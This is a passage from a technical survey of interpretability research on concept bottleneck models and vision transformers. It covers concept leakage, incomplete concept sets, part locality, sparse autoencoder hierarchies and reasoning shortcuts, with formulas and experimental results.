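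Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, use a measure that is sensitive to such movement. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. Then they train one classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts, and record how much better the second classifier does. They repeat this as they add concepts, average the positive gaps, and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. In their example, a model that classifies celebrities as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". "Young" should barely help with the task, so if a classifier does well on its score alone, that suggests leakage, even when the model predicts "young" accurately.

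A more drastic approach is to make the concepts meaningless and see whether the model's accuracy falls. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shuffled the concept labels among the training images and retrained several models. Each concept kept its frequency and its correlations with the other concepts, but a picture of a trout might now carry the concept labels of a bicycle. If a model relies on the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

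| Model | How it represents concepts | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | Yes or no, each predicted separately | 1.0% |
| Latent class CBM | Yes or no, linked by typical combinations | 1.0% |
| Stochastic CBM | Linked by correlated random scores | 5.0% |
| Label-free CBM | Continuous scores, learned from an image–text model | 65.3% |

The label-free CBM had scored 64.8% with the correct concept labels, so the meaning of its 892 concepts contributed essentially nothing to its accuracy. This fits the earlier finding about random concepts. Several hundred continuous scores preserve most of the information in the image representation, whatever they are called.

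Correcting concepts produced the same pattern. When Park set 50 randomly chosen concepts to their reference values in models trained on the correct labels, the latent class CBM's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 67.5%, while the label-free CBM's fell from 64.8% to 61.2%. The reference values came from CLIP, the image–text model, and not from people, so they contain mistakes, but they were the same for every model.

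A model that fails the shuffling test clearly doesn't need its concepts to mean anything. Passing is weaker evidence, because the test retrains the model. An auditor would want to certify a different network from the one that scored 1%, and correct concept labels might give that network more opportunities to leak than random labels gave the retrained one. The comparison also left out the ordinary jointly trained soft CBM, the design that earlier work had criticised most.

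### Incomplete concept sets

A list of concepts is complete for a task if, once the concepts are known, the image has nothing more to say about the answer:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$$

Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of reptiles, which a model cannot reliably recognise if its list of concepts omits "scales". When the list is incomplete, leakage is the only way for the model to predict more accurately than its concepts allow.

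Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a CBM's concept scores can leak information about a concept it wasn't given. They generated data from three independent yes-or-no concepts and set the answer to "yes" if at least two were present. Then they trained a CBM jointly with only the first two concepts. These determine the answer when both are present or both are absent, but when exactly one is present, the answer depends on the missing third. The true values of the two concepts therefore allow an AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive above a random negative) of at most 0.875, which a network given those values reached. The CBM reached 0.999, and each of its two scores predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where chance is 0.5.

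Someone inspecting this model would see two properly named concepts and a nearly perfect classifier, and would probably conclude that the third concept doesn't matter. Adding a spare, unlabelled score did not solve the problem, because that score did not reliably represent the missing concept and sometimes encoded information about the labelled ones. In these models the inference layer's weights also overstated the importance of the first concept, so leakage distorted the apparent rule as well as the scores.

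A missing concept can also upset the relations between the known ones. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Concept frustration* with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but anyone who descends towards the Earth's centre gets closer to both poles. The traveller's concepts don't include depth, and without it the two known concepts behave inconsistently.

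To detect such cases, they compare directions in activation space. Each known concept has a direction, and a sparse autoencoder supplies unlabelled ones. The similarity of two directions $a$ and $b$ is

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a^\top F b}{\sqrt{a^\top F a}\,\sqrt{b^\top F b}}$$

where the matrix $F$ gives weight to directions that change the answer of an unrestricted classifier near its decision boundary. Two known concepts $r$ and $l$ and an unlabelled direction $j$ are frustrated if

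$$\operatorname{sign}\, s(r,l) \neq \operatorname{sign}\,[\,s(r,j)\, s(l,j)\,]$$

For the traveller, the two distances oppose each other, so the left side is negative. Depth opposes both, and the product of two negatives is positive. In 50 simulations of each geometry, the measure was higher for the round Earth than for the flat one, whereas ordinary geometric similarity, without $F$, could not distinguish them.

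Parisini and colleagues also derive the best accuracy that the true values of the known concepts permit, assuming normally distributed concepts and a linear task:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{T_1 + 2T_2 + T_3}{T_4 + \sigma^2}}$$

$T_1$ is the signal in the known concepts, $T_3$ is the part of the missing signal that correlations make recoverable, $T_4$ is the part that stays hidden, and $\sigma^2$ is noise. $T_2$ describes whether the missing concepts push the answer in the same direction as the known ones. It can be negative, and frustration acts mainly through it. In a simpler case with one known and one missing concept of equal weight, $T_1 = T_4 = 1$ and no noise, the ceiling is 75% when the two concepts are independent. It rises to 81% with a covariance of 0.5 and falls to 65% with a covariance of −0.5, because the two influences then partly cancel.

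In 600 simulated datasets, jointly trained CBMs were less accurate when the missing concepts opposed the known relations than when they reinforced them. An unrestricted classifier did about equally well in both cases, so the task had not become harder. In the opposing case, the CBMs' concept scores were also less accurate, and the correlations among those scores were further from the true ones. Checking one concept at a time would detect only the drop in accuracy, not the errors in the relations between concepts.

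The evidence from real data is weaker. One task was detecting sarcasm in headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and emotional intensity as the missing one, and the other was distinguishing gulls from terns. In both, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the first two, with a p-value of 0.0488. That is barely below the usual 0.05 threshold, and it comes from ten cross-validation folds, which share most of their training data. The researchers also knew in advance which concept was missing, and finding an unknown one in a large model would be much harder.

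### The case for leakage

If leakage often compensates for a missing concept, one response is to find the concept and add it to the list. Espinosa Zarlenga instead defends allowing the leakage and controlling how it occurs. The argument has three premises.

The first premise, that concept lists are usually incomplete, is hard to dispute for most realistic tasks. Labelling is expensive, and nobody can know beforehand every concept that a future task will need. Generating concepts automatically doesn't solve this either, since models built on those concepts still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks.

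The second is that an accurate model then has to leak. This is almost true by definition, because a model that receives only the concepts cannot use information about the answer that is in the image but missing from the concepts. The size of the loss has to be measured. Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 concepts in a bird dataset, where the full set distinguishes all 200 species. An independently trained CBM identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid CBM, which had 500 unlabelled activations alongside the 22 concepts, identified 73.3%.

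The benefit of leakage can disappear when the list of concepts is longer. On CIFAR-100, the latent class CBM that passed the shuffling test was slightly more accurate than the label-free CBM that failed it. When Park deleted 90% of the individual concept labels at random, the label-free CBM became more accurate, at 63.4% versus 60.9%. Leakage seems to help accuracy most when good concept labels are scarce.

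The third premise is that a leaky model can still respond properly to corrections. Some don't. On the reduced bird task, several leaky designs failed to improve when users supplied the true concepts, much as in the lamp example. Espinosa Zarlenga attributes this to how they were trained, and calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must split into a part $\bar{C}_i$, which a correction changes, and a residual $R_i$, which it leaves alone. The residuals together must contain the information that the concept list lacks:

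$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

And the information about each concept must sit in the part that corrections change:

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

where $-i$ means all the other concepts.

The proposed remedy is to add a term to the training objective, namely the model's error on the task when every concept has its true value. If corrections leave the residual intact and the inference layer is flexible enough, the lowest achievable value of this error is

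$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$$

The data fix $H(Y \mid C)$, so reducing the error means putting as much of the missing information as possible into the residual. The model is in effect trained with corrections, so any information hidden where corrections overwrite it is useless during training.

This addresses the first condition but not the second. For the second, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on a hypothesis that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the supplied concept values is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere. The experiments partly support this. With the extra term, designs that had not responded to corrections began to benefit from them, including the hybrid CBM with its 500 unlabelled activations. Even an ordinary network with no concept training became correctable through 22 chosen neurons, which predicted their assigned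 concepts with a mean AUC of about 0.81.

Leakage alone is therefore not a good reason to reject a model. A leaky model can be accurate, its named concepts can be about as reliable as those of a stricter model (the mean AUC was 0.937 for the hybrid and 0.939 for the independent CBM), and an expert can improve its answers by supplying facts. But Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage may severely weaken these corrections when new data differs from the training data, and may make it easier for a model to exploit accidental correlations. The paper treats the second worry as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to refute it.

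Even when leakage is benign, the model does not reason only through the named concepts. The residual has to contain information about the answer that the concepts lack, and the model becomes more accurate by using it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user cannot fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning, but replies that the same is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts, whether or not the model leaks.

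This reply seems to confuse why a bird belongs to its species with why the model gave its answer. If the list of concepts is incomplete, no set of concept values can fully explain why the bird belongs to its species. But if a strict model receives only yes-or-no values that don't leak, and combines them by a visible linear rule, those values fully explain its answer, even when the answer is wrong. An auditor who wants to know how the model works can get this explanation from the strict model but not from the leaky one.

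Espinosa Zarlenga also compares the inference layers' weights. For each species, the five largest weights in the hybrid and independent CBMs shared an average of 4.31 entries, against 4.45 for two independent CBMs with different random seeds. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.01. The hybrid therefore seems to use the named concepts much as the independent CBM does. However, 500 activations with small weights can together outweigh five with large weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much of a particular answer comes from the concepts.

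A hybrid CBM makes that question testable because its unlabelled activations are separate from its concept scores. An auditor could keep a bird's concept scores fixed, replace its 500 unlabelled activations with those from another bird that has the same concepts, and count how often the predicted species changes. The auditor can't make such a clean swap in a model whose leakage is spread through the decimals of the concept scores themselves.

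## Whether the signal for a part is about that part

A bird classifier reasons from parts to the whole only if it meets three conditions. It has to detect the parts, such as a black bill. Its signal for the bill has to depend on the region of the image that shows the bill. And the arrangement of the parts has to matter, so that a bill, two wings and a tail scattered over the picture don't count as a bird. A concept audit tests detection. High accuracy on that test is weak evidence of the other two conditions, because in ordinary photographs bills are nearly always attached to birds.

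### Asking about a missing part

The simplest way to separate detection from locality is to erase the part and leave everything else. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this to 452 photographs of everyday objects, removing from each a part that the object can't work without, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They then asked nine current vision-language models, which answer questions about images, whether the part was visible. The models were right 94% to 100% of the time on the original photographs but only 40% to 70% of the time on the edited ones, compared with 98% for human annotators. On the edited photographs, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol 47%. All nine models were wrong on the same 73 edited photographs.

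An auditor who used only the originals would have concluded that these models detect handlebars and spouts almost perfectly. However, the wrong answers alone don't show why the models fail. In one smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear probe distinguished edited from original images with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94 from the second layer on, while the model's own immediate answer reached 0.82. The model may therefore encode that the part is missing but fail to use that information. But Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have picked up traces of the editing.

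### Reading a head from a wing

Many interpretable vision models process the whole image first, then use an attention map to select the activations at a part, such as a bird's bill, and predict that part's attributes from them. This assumes that the activations at the bill's position describe the bill. But in a vision transformer, image patches exchange information in every layer, so by the last layer those activations may describe the whole bird. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) call this fault metonymy, after the figure of speech in which one thing stands for another connected to it.

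They divided each object into parts and averaged a network's final activations over one part at a time. From each average they trained a linear classifier to predict the attributes of every part, including the others. For the attributes of part $g$, their measure of part specificity is

$$PS_g = \text{mAP}_g(\text{matching regions}) - \text{mAP}_g(\text{other regions})$$

where mAP (mean average precision) measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. If the wing's activations predict the head's attributes as well as the head's own activations do, the result is zero.

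A low value can simply reflect correlations between a bird's parts. Birds with dark heads often have dark wings, so a classifier that saw only the wing could guess something about the head. To account for this, the researchers reran the same networks with attention between parts blocked in every layer, so a part's activations could depend only on its own region.

| Network | Birds, normal | Birds, blocked | Faces, normal | Faces, blocked |
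|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

On faces, the wrong region normally predicted an attribute almost as well as the right one, but blocking attention widened the gap between them to about a quarter of the scale. Correlations in the data can't explain the change, because both runs used the same data. The change was smaller on birds, probably because the colours of a bird's parts do predict one another.

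To remedy this, Aniraj and colleagues trained a two-stage model that first finds the parts and then processes each one in isolation. The mAP for attribute predictions fell only slightly on birds, from 34.7% to 34.2%, but on faces it fell from 72.0% to 63.5%. On chest X-rays, the AUROC fell from 87.6% to 81.0%. These losses roughly indicate how much the ordinary model had depended on the rest of the image.

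Adding the two stages' predictions brought accuracy to 73.9% on faces and 88.4% on X-rays, slightly above the ordinary model. Aniraj and colleagues conclude that users don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, but that seems too strong because the sum includes the unrestricted predictions, so the combined answer loses the guarantee of locality.

The X-ray experiment also measured how often the most predictive part overlapped with the area radiologists had outlined. The two-stage model raised this from 58% to 76% of cases. But any overlap counted, and the two-stage model found larger parts, so some of the improvement may come from their size.

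Relying on context can be reasonable. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) points out that some parts may be impossible to identify in isolation from their object. A patch of brown fur could belong to a dog's leg or a horse's neck, and a model has to use the rest of the animal to decide. Context becomes a problem when it replaces evidence of the part instead of helping to interpret it, so that the model reports a brown leg whether or not the leg is in the picture.

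### Three tests of locality in concept bottleneck models

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested CBMs for this. They used three measures of how far a concept's score moves when the concept itself stays the same:

- Locality leakage is the largest change that an adversary can cause by altering only pixels outside the concept's region.
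- Locality intervention is the largest difference in score between the image and any other real image in which the concept has the same true value.
- Locality masking compares the effect of blacking out the concept's own region with the effect of blacking out another concept's region.

The first measure has "leakage" in its name, but it measures something different from the leakage in the previous section. A "black bill" score that depends only on the bill can still leak the species through the bill's exact shade. A score copied from the legs isn't local, but if bills and legs always match, it may contain nothing beyond the bill's true label.

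The measures can also disagree. In one experiment, every image had several positions, each with a triangle or a square chosen independently of the others, so using other positions could not help the model predict a shape. A seven-layer CBM predicted all the shapes perfectly, yet an adversary could move a shape's score across its whole range (1.000) by changing only the other positions. Blacking out the shape itself moved the score by 0.500, while blacking out another shape moved it by only 0.052, so the model mostly used the right region on these images. The adversarial measure describes a worst case and should not count as evidence of what a model normally relies on.

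Masking was much less reassuring on bird photographs, where blacking out the relevant part moved the score by 0.113 on average and blacking out an unrelated part moved it by 0.107. In one example the model still predicted the tail's colour correctly with the tail masked, which Raman and colleagues attribute to inference from the head and body. A label-free CBM was less sensitive to masking, but its score also moved about as much for an unrelated part (0.052) as for the relevant one (0.053). In everyday scenes, where the concepts were whole objects such as bowls and spoons, the gap was wider (0.144 for the relevant object and 0.095 for an unrelated one).

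Locality intervention is harder to interpret because it keeps the concept's label fixed but not its pixels. Two birds with red tails can have different shades of red, and the score may legitimately change in response. Still, the measure fell when the training data included more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 on the synthetic images and 0.14 on the birds and everyday scenes. When the training data includes dark heads with pale tails, head color is a less reliable predictor of tail color.

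### Keeping the parts and changing their arrangement

In an influential 2022 test of arrangement, Baker and Elder cut silhouettes in half horizontally, mirrored the bottom half and rejoined the halves. This preserves most local details but spoils the overall shape. They concluded that deep networks didn't capture human sensitivity to how the pieces of a shape fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) notes two weaknesses of the method. Mirroring does nothing to a symmetrical shape, and plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences.

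Their own test uses pictures made from the same 16 square patches. In one order the patches form a wolf, for example, and in another an elephant. A model gets credit only if it recognises both animals, so the score is

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

where $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures in pair $i$ and the $y$ values are their correct labels. There are nine categories, so random guessing would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs. A model that merely tallied the patches would give both pictures the same label and never succeed.

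Results for 86 models ranged from almost zero to nearly human. Two vision transformers of the same size had similar accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The one trained on category labels recognised both pictures in 23.6% of pairs, while SigLIP, trained on images with captions, did so in 77.8%. Ordinary accuracy evidently doesn't show whether a model is sensitive to arrangement. A preference for shape over texture doesn't seem to show this either, because training methods that strengthened the preference hardly raised the score.

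Models could classify the anagram pairs just by recognising small details where two patches meet. To check this, Doshi and colleagues tested BagNets, networks that can only combine information within small neighbourhoods. BagNets classified 41% to 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly but only 1.4% to 5.5% of the anagram pairs, so details at the seams don't seem to be enough. They also restricted attention inside a version of DINOv2 that scored 61%. Performance dropped sharply when each patch could attend only to its close neighbours, especially if the restriction was in the middle layers, but hardly changed when each patch could attend only to distant patches. *When Models See Wholes*, a follow-up, reports that high-scoring models also preserve the positions of patches into deeper layers.

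These findings are in tension with the demand for locality. DINOv2 needs long-range attention to recognise arrangements, but that attention also spreads information about the whole object into the activations at each part. In the metonymy study, a DINOv2 network had the lowest part specificity of any network on faces. A transformer can therefore be good at recognising arrangements partly because its signal for each part is not confined to that part. An auditor who finds poor locality should not conclude that the model ignores how the parts fit together.

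The pieces in the anagram test are arbitrary squares rather than parts such as wings or trunks, and Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't directly measure composition from parts. It can show that rearranging an image changes the model's answer, but not that the model represents a head as attached to a neck. A result about shape in general would show even less about parts. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the recent models it tested can use shape to tell an object from its background, but a model can do this without knowing the object's parts.

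### How sparse autoencoders distort hierarchies

So far the auditor has known which part to look for. An SAE finds its own features, but these don't always register both the whole and its parts. A general feature often goes silent when a more specific one is active, which is called feature absorption. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that stops responding to "Lily" once another feature specialises in that name. An SAE can also learn a single feature for a combination, such as "red triangle", instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle".

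Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, explains both effects by the training objective. In its basic form, an SAE minimises the average over inputs of

$$\|x - Wz - b\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_d z_d, \qquad z_d \ge 0, \quad \|w_d\| = 1$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $z_d$ is the strength of feature $d$, $w_d$ is its direction (a column of $W$) and $b$ is a constant. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features.

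Suppose a network represents every dog by one unit along some direction and adds a perpendicular unit for labradors. An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs a labrador at a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. If the labrador feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same vector equally well by itself at a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which reduces the penalty on total strength. Turning the feature this way doesn't worsen the reconstruction or raise the penalty on other inputs, because every labrador is a dog. The "dog" feature then responds only to dogs that aren't labradors.

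Dorrell derives a general condition that any optimal dictionary has to satisfy. For "dog" and "labrador" it reduces to a statement about the angle $\theta$ between their directions. The value $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of

$$\frac{z_{\text{lab}} - m}{m}$$

over the inputs for which "dog" is inactive, where $m$ is the average strength of "labrador". If "labrador" is only ever active together with "dog", it is zero on all of these inputs and the expression is always −1. Then $\cos\theta$ has to be 1, which means that the two features point in the same direction and are really one feature. An optimal dictionary therefore can't keep a general feature and a distinct specific feature that is active only alongside it.

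The SAE needs separate features for "red" and "triangle" because each also occurs without the other. But adding a third feature for red triangles lowers the sparsity penalty on them by the same amount, from 2 to 1.41, so training favours adding it if the SAE has spare capacity. With an extremely large dictionary, one feature for every data point is an optimal solution. A "red triangle" feature may therefore reflect the size of the dictionary, and is weak evidence that the network itself binds the colour to the shape.

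In an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model, Dorrell found no violations of the condition among about 14 million pairs of features, but did find violations when the same SAE processed French text or code, which differ from its training data. The theory describes an idealised optimum, which the encoders in real SAEs may not reach. Still, it is a good reason for auditors not to treat an inactive feature as a missing concept. The condition depends on when features are active, not on what they mean, so it should apply to parts as well. If "beak" is never active without "bird", the "bird" feature may be inactive for exactly the birds whose beaks are visible.

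### Learned links between parts and wholes

Researchers have responded by building the hierarchy into the SAE. The usual way to find parent-child pairs among existing features is to check whether one feature is active nearly every time the other is. Cao and colleagues show that this produces false pairs. A feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", qualified as the parent of a feature for political words, such as "Republican", because it was also weakly active on those words. Another feature, which had no discernible meaning but was active on a fifth of all words, qualified as the parent of many others.

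They therefore add a condition on meaning. They train a probe to detect when the child is active, take its direction $d^*$ as the true direction of the child's concept, and compute

$$\min(d^* \cdot d_{\text{child}},\ d^* \cdot d_{\text{parent}})$$

from the directions of the two features. The score is high only if both point towards the concept. Their Tree SAE assigns each child a parent during training and allows the child to be active only when the parent is. It found more pairs that met both conditions than the other SAEs they tested, also on GPT-2 small.

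Tree SAE links general features to more specific ones, not wholes to parts. More importantly, its design forces each child feature to depend on its parent. The ordinary SAE objective discourages such nested features and Tree SAE requires them, so neither an absorbed feature nor a neat tree is good evidence of how the language model organises its concepts.

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, look for actual parts. They train one SAE on CLIP's representation of the whole image and another on the activations of its individual patches. A "bridge" then predicts the image-level features from the patch-level ones:

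$$\hat{z}_{\text{image}} = \text{ReLU}(C \bar{z}_{\text{patch}} + b)$$

Here $\bar{z}_{\text{patch}}$ pools each patch feature over all positions, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The matrix $C$ has no negative entries and few positive ones, and each positive entry is a proposed link from a part to a whole. The researchers fit the bridge, then alternate between adjusting the patch features to suit it and refitting it.

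They tested the links on Part-ImageNet, which lists the parts of 11 broad categories, such as the head, body, wing, foot and tail of a bird. For each category and part they chose the best-matching feature, then compared the links between these features with the list.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned bridge | 0.897 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| Co-occurrence | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.714 |
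| Pointwise mutual information | 0.923 | 0.300 | 0.453 |

The bridge recovers more of the true part–whole pairs than simple statistics do. Much of its advantage comes from the final adjustments, which raised recall from 0.675 to 0.889. But the list of true pairs only records which parts birds have, so matching it doesn't show how CLIP recognises a bird. The bridge is a regression fitted to activations, so it can link wings to birds because wings help to predict the "bird" feature, even if CLIP computes that feature from something else. Pooling also discards the positions of the parts, so the bridge can't distinguish a bird from a jumble of its parts.

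The steering experiment seems closer to a causal test, but it leaves open whether CLIP computes the whole from the part. Benou and Riklin Raviv suppressed a part's feature within the region that showed the part and measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class. Suppressing "snake body" lowered it by up to 16.7 percentage points on average, while suppressing random features had almost no effect. This shows that the bridge has selective effects on the classifier's answer. However, the change passed through the bridge and then through a classifier trained on the image-level features, never through CLIP's own layers.

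Editing CLIP's activations could provide a more direct answer. The patch activations in this study come from the second-to-last layer, so an experimenter could remove the wing feature there, run the last layer as usual, and see whether the "bird" feature weakens. But the metonymy results suggest that the activations at the wing may already contain information about the whole bird, and the edit could remove some of that too. Erasing the wing from the photograph would be a useful second test, because the rest of the bird would stay in view.

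## Right answers from wrong concepts or wrong rules

A "black bill" score that depends on the rest of the bird measures more than its name implies. A concept's meaning can drift much further from its name when nobody labels the concepts and the model learns only from correct answers. Neuro-symbolic predictors often learn this way. A neural network extracts the concepts, and a logical formula written by a person derives the answer from them. The designer therefore decides how the concepts are used and combined before training starts, but the network still has to learn what they mean.

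### Pedestrians and red lights

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road. The network outputs the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian", but the training images are labeled only "stop" or "go". If the network learns to output "red light" in both situations and never outputs "pedestrian", the car still stops when it should. But suppose engineers later reuse the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The ambulance could then fail to stop for a pedestrian because the network outputs "red light" instead.

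| Scene | Network's output | Car's decision | Correct ambulance decision | Ambulance's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | neither | go | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | stop | go |
| Both | red light | stop | stop | go |

The car decides correctly in every scene, but the ambulance drives at pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a concept extractor that fits the training labels as well as any extractor could but does not learn the true concepts.

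More images of the same kind don't help. A model of this type computes the probability of an answer $y$ by adding up the probabilities of all concept combinations $c$ from which the rule derives $y$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,\beta^*(c) = y} p(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\beta^*$ is the correct rule. Training raises this sum, but the sum doesn't depend on how the model divides the probability among the combinations. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two handwritten digits labelled only with their total. Nine pairs of digits add up to 10, and a network could output (8, 2) for all of them without learning to read the individual digits. Similarly, the car's shortcut would fit another thousand pedestrians labelled "stop" just as well as it fit the first thousand. Even a training set that contains every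 possible scene doesn't rule out the shortcut, and test accuracy doesn't reveal it.

It is possible to count the shortcuts if the image always determines the true concepts and the concepts always determine the label. Let $\alpha$ be the map from the true concepts $g$ to the concepts that the network outputs. The number of maps that fit the training labels is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\{\beta^*(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\}$$

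For the car, a clear road has to map to "neither", and each of the other three scenes can map to any of the three combinations that mean "stop". So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

Labels from a different task are much more useful. If engineers also train the network on the ambulance's decisions, only four of the 27 maps still fit. All four detect pedestrians correctly and differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is present. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on several tasks in this way, such as predicting both the sum and the product of two digits. They trace shortcuts to the rule, the combinations in the data, the training objective and the design of the extractor.

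A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights has a problem even if it is never used as an ambulance. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that its explanation for stopping at a crossing would be a red light that isn't there. An engineer could also prove formally that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is active, but the proof would not cover actual pedestrians.

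### When the model learns the rule too

Ordinary concept bottleneck models (CBMs) learn their combination rule, which leaves more room for error. Bortolotti and colleagues describe such a model with two maps: $\alpha$ from true concepts to learned concepts, as before, and $\beta$ from learned concepts to the label. The model has the intended semantics if

$$\alpha(g) = \psi(Pg), \qquad \beta(c) = \beta^*(P^{-1}\psi^{-1}(c))$$

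where $P$ puts the concepts in a different order and $\psi$ renames the values of each concept one to one. The definition allows for this because concepts learned without labels have no names. A lamp model might represent "left switch down" instead of "left switch up", and if its rule takes the reversal into account, nothing is wrong with it.

A model that fits all training labels without having the intended semantics has a joint reasoning shortcut. This can happen in three ways:

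- The rule is right and the concepts are wrong, as in the car.
- The concepts and the rule are both wrong, but their errors cancel out on the training data.
- The concepts are right and the rule is wrong.

An audit of single concepts examines only $\alpha$, so it cannot detect a wrong rule applied to correct concepts. A better probe or a larger test set would only confirm that $\alpha$ is perfect.

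If $\alpha(g) = g$, however, fitting the training labels forces $\beta(g) = \beta^*(g)$ for every combination in the data. The rule can then be wrong only on combinations missing from the data, like the two raised switches that separate OR from XOR. Someone who already trusts the concepts can test the rule on those combinations, provided there aren't too many of them.

### Parity by subtraction

In the digit experiment from the first section, for example, the training data for judging whether a sum is odd lacked even–odd pairs. A model can fit these data by coding odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtracting the second code from the first.

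| First digit | Second digit | Sum is odd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | 0 |
| odd | odd | 0 | 0 |
| odd | even | 1 | 1 |
| even | odd | 1 | −1 |

The label −1 doesn't exist, and a model that answers "odd" only when the difference is 1 gets every pair of the missing kind wrong.

Whether an audit detects a problem here depends on which concepts it tests. If the concepts are the ten digits, the extractor is also at fault because it merges 3 with 7, so a probe of its output could not tell them apart. If the auditor only tests for "the digit is odd", both concepts pass perfectly and only the rule is at fault.

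Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM on these pairs with different kinds of help. Concept labels give the true digits. Rule labels train the inference layer directly on true digits paired with the correct answer. The scores are F1 for the predicted label.

| Concept labels | Rule labels | Familiar kinds of pair | Missing kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | all | 0.99 | 0.01 |
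| all | none | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| all | all | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 is far worse than guessing, and is what one would expect from a consistently wrong rule such as subtraction. The answers were reliable only with both kinds of label. Even then, the rule scored 0.69 on the missing kind when the researchers gave it the true digits, and scores varied widely between runs.

### Counting the solutions that fit

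The counting formula extends to learned rules under the same two assumptions. The number of joint reasoning shortcuts, considering only maps that give one definite output for each input, is

$$\sum_{(\alpha,\beta)} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} \; - \; C$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs $(\alpha, \beta)$ with the intended semantics.

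The parity task has few enough solutions to count by hand if the true concepts are just "odd" and "even" and the model applies the same extractor to both digits. The extractor can keep the two values, swap them, or merge them into one. Merging doesn't fit the training data because (odd, even) and (even, even) would get the same answer. If the extractor keeps the values, the training data fix three of the rule's four entries and leave the fourth free, so two rules fit. Two more fit if it swaps them. Of these four solutions, two have the intended semantics and two are joint shortcuts. In both shortcuts the extractor separates odd from even correctly, although in one it swaps their names. Adding the missing kind of pair to the training data eliminates both shortcuts.

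The number of shortcuts can be very large if the concepts are individual digits. Bortolotti and colleagues estimated it for reduced versions of the parity task in which every kind of pair was present. In one small version, they counted 63 shortcuts when the rule was given and about 111,000 when it was learned. In the largest version, the counts were about 262,000 and 5 × 10²⁰. But most of the shortcuts with a learned rule differ only in how the rule would treat concept values that the extractor never outputs. Without these duplicates, about 127 remain in the small version and 4.2 million in the largest. Learning the rule therefore multiplied the number of meaningfully different shortcuts by about 2 and 16, respectively, a much smaller increase than in the raw counts.

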